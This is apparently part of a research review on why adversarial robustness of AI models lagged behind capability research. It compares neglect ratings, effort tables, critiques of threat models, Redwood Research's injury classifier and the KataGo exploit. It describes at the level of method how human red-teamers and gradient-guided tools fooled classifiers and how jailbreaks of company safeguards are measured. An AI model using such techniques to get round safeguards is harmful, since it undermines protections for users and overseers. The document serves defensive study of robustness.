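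These results can't yet be combined because each tester measures something different. Anthropic reports flaws per attempt, OpenAI reports refusal rates, the UK institute reports hours and FAR.AI reports dollars. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that lead the field in the West, released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it before the consultation closes on 21 December.

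## Neglect and the rival explanations of the lag

Between 2022 and 2025, several groups assessed how promising or neglected adversarial robustness research was. The two that rated neglectedness both rated it low, though each identified parts of the problem that few people had studied. If they were right, something else must explain much of the lag behind capability. The main candidates are effort spent on the wrong attacks, the cost of data and computing power, and the difficulty of the problem.

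### Judgements made at the time

In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks rated research areas for importance, neglectedness and tractability, giving up to three dots on each criterion. More dots for neglectedness mean that fewer people work on the area.

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
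| Anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or events) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden triggers planted in models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Getting models to be honest | 3 | 3 | 2 |

They rated robustness among the least neglected areas because many researchers were working on it. At least one robustness paper had more than 10,000 citations, whereas the most cited paper on anomaly detection had just over 1,000. They made two exceptions. Academics rarely studied the robustness of large systems because they lacked the computing power, and few people worked on attacks that the defender cannot specify in advance or that change the input a lot.

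FAR.AI reached nearly the same verdict in March 2023. Its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rated the neglectedness of adversarial robustness as low and its tractability as low to medium. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the world economy), 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. These are subjective guesses, and the problem would count as solved even if attackers could still trick an AI system out of 10% more in a trade, as long as they could not cause a catastrophe.

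The most recent of these judgements comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 53 took part. They rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The team ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings by the product of their two average scores.

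Robustness to perturbations ranked 65th, with 3.25 for importance and a neutral 3.00 for tractability. Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection ranked 51st, with 3.75 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Monitoring of language-model agents ranked fourth, with 4.67 and 4.22. The low scores for robustness are a little surprising because O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had published in the areas concerned, and specialists usually think well of their own subject.

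But only four people rated each of the two robustness areas. If one rater had scored perturbations two points higher on both questions, that area would have ranked about 44th. The survey also had no question about neglect. A neutral score for tractability could mean the problem is hard, or that $10 million is small compared with what funders have already spent. DARPA's GARD programme alone cost an estimated $60 million to $110 million.

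### Effort and results side by side

The table puts the estimates of effort from earlier sections next to the measured results. The rows overlap because the arXiv lists contain most of the academic work in the other rows.

| Body of work | Estimated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers on adversarial examples | 4,000 to 16,500 person-years | No single measure |
| DARPA's GARD programme | 300 to 550 person-years | Public testing tools, but no published scores for its defences |
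| CIFAR-10 leaderboard | 67 papers, about 34 person-years | Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 73.71% |
| Defence papers on Carlini's list | About 2,050 person-years | 2 of 41 image defences held up when others retested them by hand |
| Papers on attacking and defending language models | About 1,500 person-years | None of 12 retested defences held up |
| Anthropic's filters | 25 to 45 person-years | No universal jailbreak of the newest version in about 1,736 hours |

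The clearest results came from the least labour, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the field simply lacked people. This pattern is partly misleading because a leaderboard keeps only the successful papers, and its 67 are about one in sixty of the defence papers. Nobody could have known in advance which ideas would work, so some of the labour on failed projects should be counted toward the successful ones. Anthropic also set itself a narrower task than the academics did. Still, the amount of work alone does not explain which bodies of work succeeded.

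### The case for neglect

The effort was small compared with capability research. Adversarial machine learning made up about 1.8% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024, and its share fell by about a third in the United States. Researchers published about four times as many articles on large language models over the same years.

A small share matters less if capability research also improves robustness; otherwise, robustness needs its own funding. Capability research partly helped with images, as better image generators supplied much of the gain on CIFAR-10 after 2020. It has mostly not made language models more robust. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that general progress barely helped adversarial robustness, and the UK AI Security Institute later found the same in its tests.

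The argument that adversarial robustness was neglected is stronger when based on computing power than on the number of researchers. Academics wrote nearly all the articles on adversarial machine learning, so the organisations with the most chips published very little of the work. University groups could attack and defend a small CIFAR-10 network, but they could not train a large language model, let alone retrain one repeatedly against new attacks. The field could therefore have produced thousands of papers on small models and still done very little work on the models that companies sell.

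The strongest evidence for neglect concerns language models. The database that Iyer and colleagues analysed has only three papers from the first half of 2023, when chatbots were already popular. Some researchers had attacked language models earlier, but most used automatic attacks or made only small edits that preserved the meaning. Results improved quickly once companies put serious work into a few subjects, and the UK institute attributes most of the difference to effort and money.

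Neglect therefore explains the lag best for company safeguards. It explains the lag worst for CIFAR-10, because the record there rose more slowly after 2020, when the literature was growing fastest.

Whether the total was small also depends on what it is compared with. The FAR.AI essay rated neglectedness as low, yet described a decade of research as small beside what would follow once a large part of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI. It expected spending to match all current spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. In 2023 few people were losing large sums to attacks on AI, so companies had little reason to pay for defences. Robustness seems to have been both a crowded academic speciality and an underfunded security problem.

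### What other fields did with similar numbers

Critics of the neglect explanation can point to fields that produced useful methods from fewer papers. Toner and Acharya found 4,039 papers on reward learning in 2021, about two-thirds as many as the 6,154 in their robustness clusters. Reward learning includes learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second scores highly. Chatbot developers now use this method widely, though only some of the 4,039 papers dealt with it.

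Human feedback had an easier standard to meet, however, because it succeeds if it improves most answers, while a defence has to hold in the worst case. A filter that stops 90% of attacks would look excellent on an average-case test, but an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

Learning from human feedback is not robust either. The model that predicts people's preferences can give high scores to gibberish, and trainers keep the chatbot from exploiting this by penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. The method spread because it is useful despite that weakness, so its success is little evidence of how much work robustness would take.

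In his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared the best generated images of 2014 with those of 2017, then compared adversarial robustness in 2013 and 2019. He called the progress in robustness "less impressive", although it covered twice as many years. His slides give no figures for the people or money behind either field, so they show that robustness advanced more slowly but not why.

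Other comparisons favour robustness. Transparency research had about as many papers (5,004 on interpretability in Toner and Acharya's data) and a large community, but Hendrycks and Woodside gave it only one dot for tractability because it had repeatedly missed its own goals. They thought anomaly detection was progressing even more slowly than robustness, possibly because it was a smaller field. Across these fields, size is a poor guide to progress, and the pace of robustness research does not look exceptional.

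### Effort aimed at the wrong attackers

By 2018 some prominent researchers thought the field was working on a problem that attackers did not pose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that defence papers mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They cited about 70 papers that treated resistance to restricted changes to an input as a gain in security. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five critics, had helped to start the field with his earlier work on adversarial examples.

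They sorted attackers by what they may submit to the system:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | The usual assumption in image-defence papers |
| A given input, altered in any way that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A television advert that secretly commands a voice assistant |
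| Any input that carries a required payload | Malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | A jailbreak (added here, since chatbots came later) |

Someone might stream a pay-per-view boxing match without permission, while a model compares the video with the original to block it. The viewers want the stream to work, so the streamer's changes don't have to be invisible. The streamer can crop the picture, surround it with a large border or film a television screen. Each of these alters pixels by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, so a model that perfectly resists changes within that budget could still miss the stream.

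Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Academic researchers usually assume that the defender publishes a model and then must withstand every later attack. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them, which is much easier. In many real contests, the two sides repeatedly respond to each other. This helps explain why company safeguards did better than published defences, because a company can update its filters and close accounts after an attack, whereas the design in a paper stays fixed.

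Another criticism concerns the quality of the research more than its choice of target. Carlini wrote in 2020 that he believed in the research but found the rate at which top conferences accepted broken defences "concerning". Many of these defences hid the gradient, a flaw that researchers had exposed in 2018. He was most worried that the designers knew about the flaw and argued at length that their own defences did not have it, when in every case they did. Such papers make the research effort look larger but add almost nothing to robustness.

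The retested chatbot defences fit the misdirection explanation well, because their designers had mostly prepared for old attacks, and a real attacker can write anything.

GARD and CIFAR-10 both fit this explanation badly. DARPA designed GARD to correct many of these faults, but the programme produced no visible breakthrough. Its defences may have been better than the public record shows. Progress on CIFAR-10 slowed even though researchers had chosen to work on that problem.

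### The cost of data and computing power

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more training examples than ordinary learning, even for a very simple kind of data. This holds for any training method or type of model. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

In a simplified case, each of 3,000 pixels gives a faint hint about what a picture shows, and the model learns a weight for each hint. In ordinary use, small mistakes in the weights mostly cancel out. But an attacker can push every pixel in whichever direction makes the model more likely to err, so the effects of those mistakes add up across all 3,000. To withstand this, the model has to learn the weights much more precisely, which takes more examples.

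The extra examples need not be labeled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error on unaltered images and instability, which is how often an attack changes the model's answer. A trainer can reduce instability without labels, because the model only has to give the same answer for the original image and the altered copy. The method improved robustness on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

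The explanation that images and chips were in short supply fits CIFAR-10 very well, since most of the later gains there depended on extra images. It also changes what neglect would mean, because if that was the shortage, thousands more papers on the original 50,000 images would not have helped, while a few well-equipped teams could have made faster progress.

The benefits of more data are limited, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that enlarging the training set can lower as well as raise a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images. It cites an earlier proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. The later scaling study predicted a ceiling on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited images.

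This explanation fits the retested defences poorly. They failed because their designers had tested them with weak attacks, and no amount of training data would have revealed a hidden gradient. It also fits language models poorly, since developers train them on enormous quantities of text and the developers' experts still find jailbreaks. However, ordinary training text contains few strong attacks, so the amount of text alone may be the wrong measure.

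### Redwood Research's attempt

If the field lagged because academics had the wrong goals, people motivated by safety should have done better. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, provides a small test of this. Its staff worried about future systems for which a single failure could be a catastrophe, and they chose a harmless task to practise on. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any new sentence in which a character was injured. The attacker could write anything, so the project avoided the restriction to tiny pixel changes that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised.

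The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts based on fan fiction, a tenth of them injurious. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier mistook for safe ones, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
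- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the injury score. This added 4,904 examples.

The highlighting used the gradient, much as the attack on the cat picture did, but a person chose the words and checked that the passage still described an injury.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The 44-minute average could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67.

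Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The test set had 2,447 injurious excerpts among about 100,000, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after the training. Most of its reliability came from a very strict threshold, which blocked anything with an injury score above about 0.2%. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts at that threshold, but readers liked the resulting stories as much as unfiltered ones because the generator could try again. Retrying would not work for a system that has only one acceptable answer.

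Two misses are also too few to show whether a classifier improved. At the same rate, the team would have needed to label 1.2 million excerpts to see about 24 misses. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such low failure rates.

Four months later, Daniel Ziegler published a franker assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his forum name, dmz (2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it "fell well short". Using the rewriting tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler also wrote that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive.

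dmz blamed several choices that a second attempt could change. The contractors had orders to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team updated the model only once while collecting examples, which let contractors reuse a few tricks. The classifier was also small, at 304 million weights, and failed to learn even the examples it received. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it still labelled more than 99% of the tool-made passages in a validation set as harmless. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks.

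Redwood's Nate Thomas later compared the classifier with earlier projects in which people wrote examples to fool text models. He had tried one of Meta's models and found it substantially less robust than Redwood's. This is one person's impression of two models built for different tasks, but it suggests Redwood did at least as well as other entrants. Redwood also reported its own failure within months, which few designers of image defences had done.

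The project does not show that better motives or a more realistic attacker lead to robust models, but it is weak evidence against the neglect explanation because it was small. If its 12 authors each spent three to twelve months on it, the project took 3 to 12 person-years, not counting the labelling of nearly 400,000 excerpts. Redwood's total funding was larger, but Thomas says that about a third of the $20 million critics cited paid for Constellation, a workspace Redwood ran, and that the rest also covered other research.

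Anthropic later built filters from similar parts, with a separate classifier and paid human attackers, but used more labour, larger models and rules that staff could update. This suggests that Redwood's idea needed more work, though Anthropic's filters only had to stop detailed help with dangerous projects, whereas Redwood counted any injury as a failure. dmz concluded only that nobody should expect robustness in difficult settings to come easily.

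### A problem that is hard in itself

Game-playing programs offer some of the best evidence that adversarial robustness is hard to achieve, because their developers never neglected opponents. KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person, learned by playing against itself, so its training was aimed entirely at withstanding an opponent. Researchers at FAR.AI trained another program to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training it. Their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

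KataGo looks ahead through possible moves and is strongly superhuman when it examines 2,048 positions per move. A later version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. A Go player on the team learned the attack himself after a few games and then often beat another leading program. The weakness remained even though KataGo was highly capable and much attention had gone to opponents.

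Robustness may also have unavoidable drawbacks. The FAR.AI essay describes a "robustness tax". On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the provably robust DensePure was only as accurate in 2022 as ordinary networks had been in 2018. Theoretical work suggests a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in simplified settings. It also suggests a trade-off between resisting different kinds of attack, so that training a model to resist small changes to every pixel can make it weaker against rotations.

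These arguments don't prove that the problem is unsolvable. Cryptographers also failed for decades. Attackers broke the American government's 1970s standard cipher in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, has so far withstood intense scrutiny. The FAR.AI essay cites this history as a reason to hope that defenders could eventually win. The analogy is imperfect, because cryptographers can choose a mathematical problem that is hard to reverse and build a cipher on it, while a classifier's designers cannot choose their task, which is to reproduce human judgements about pictures or text.

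CIFAR-10 after 2020 and the Go programs fit this explanation, and company safeguards fit it least. Nobody has built a model that cannot be fooled, but the best safeguards now take experts much longer to get past. Computer security developed in a similar way. Most major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let an attacker take control remotely, but most attackers can no longer find one.
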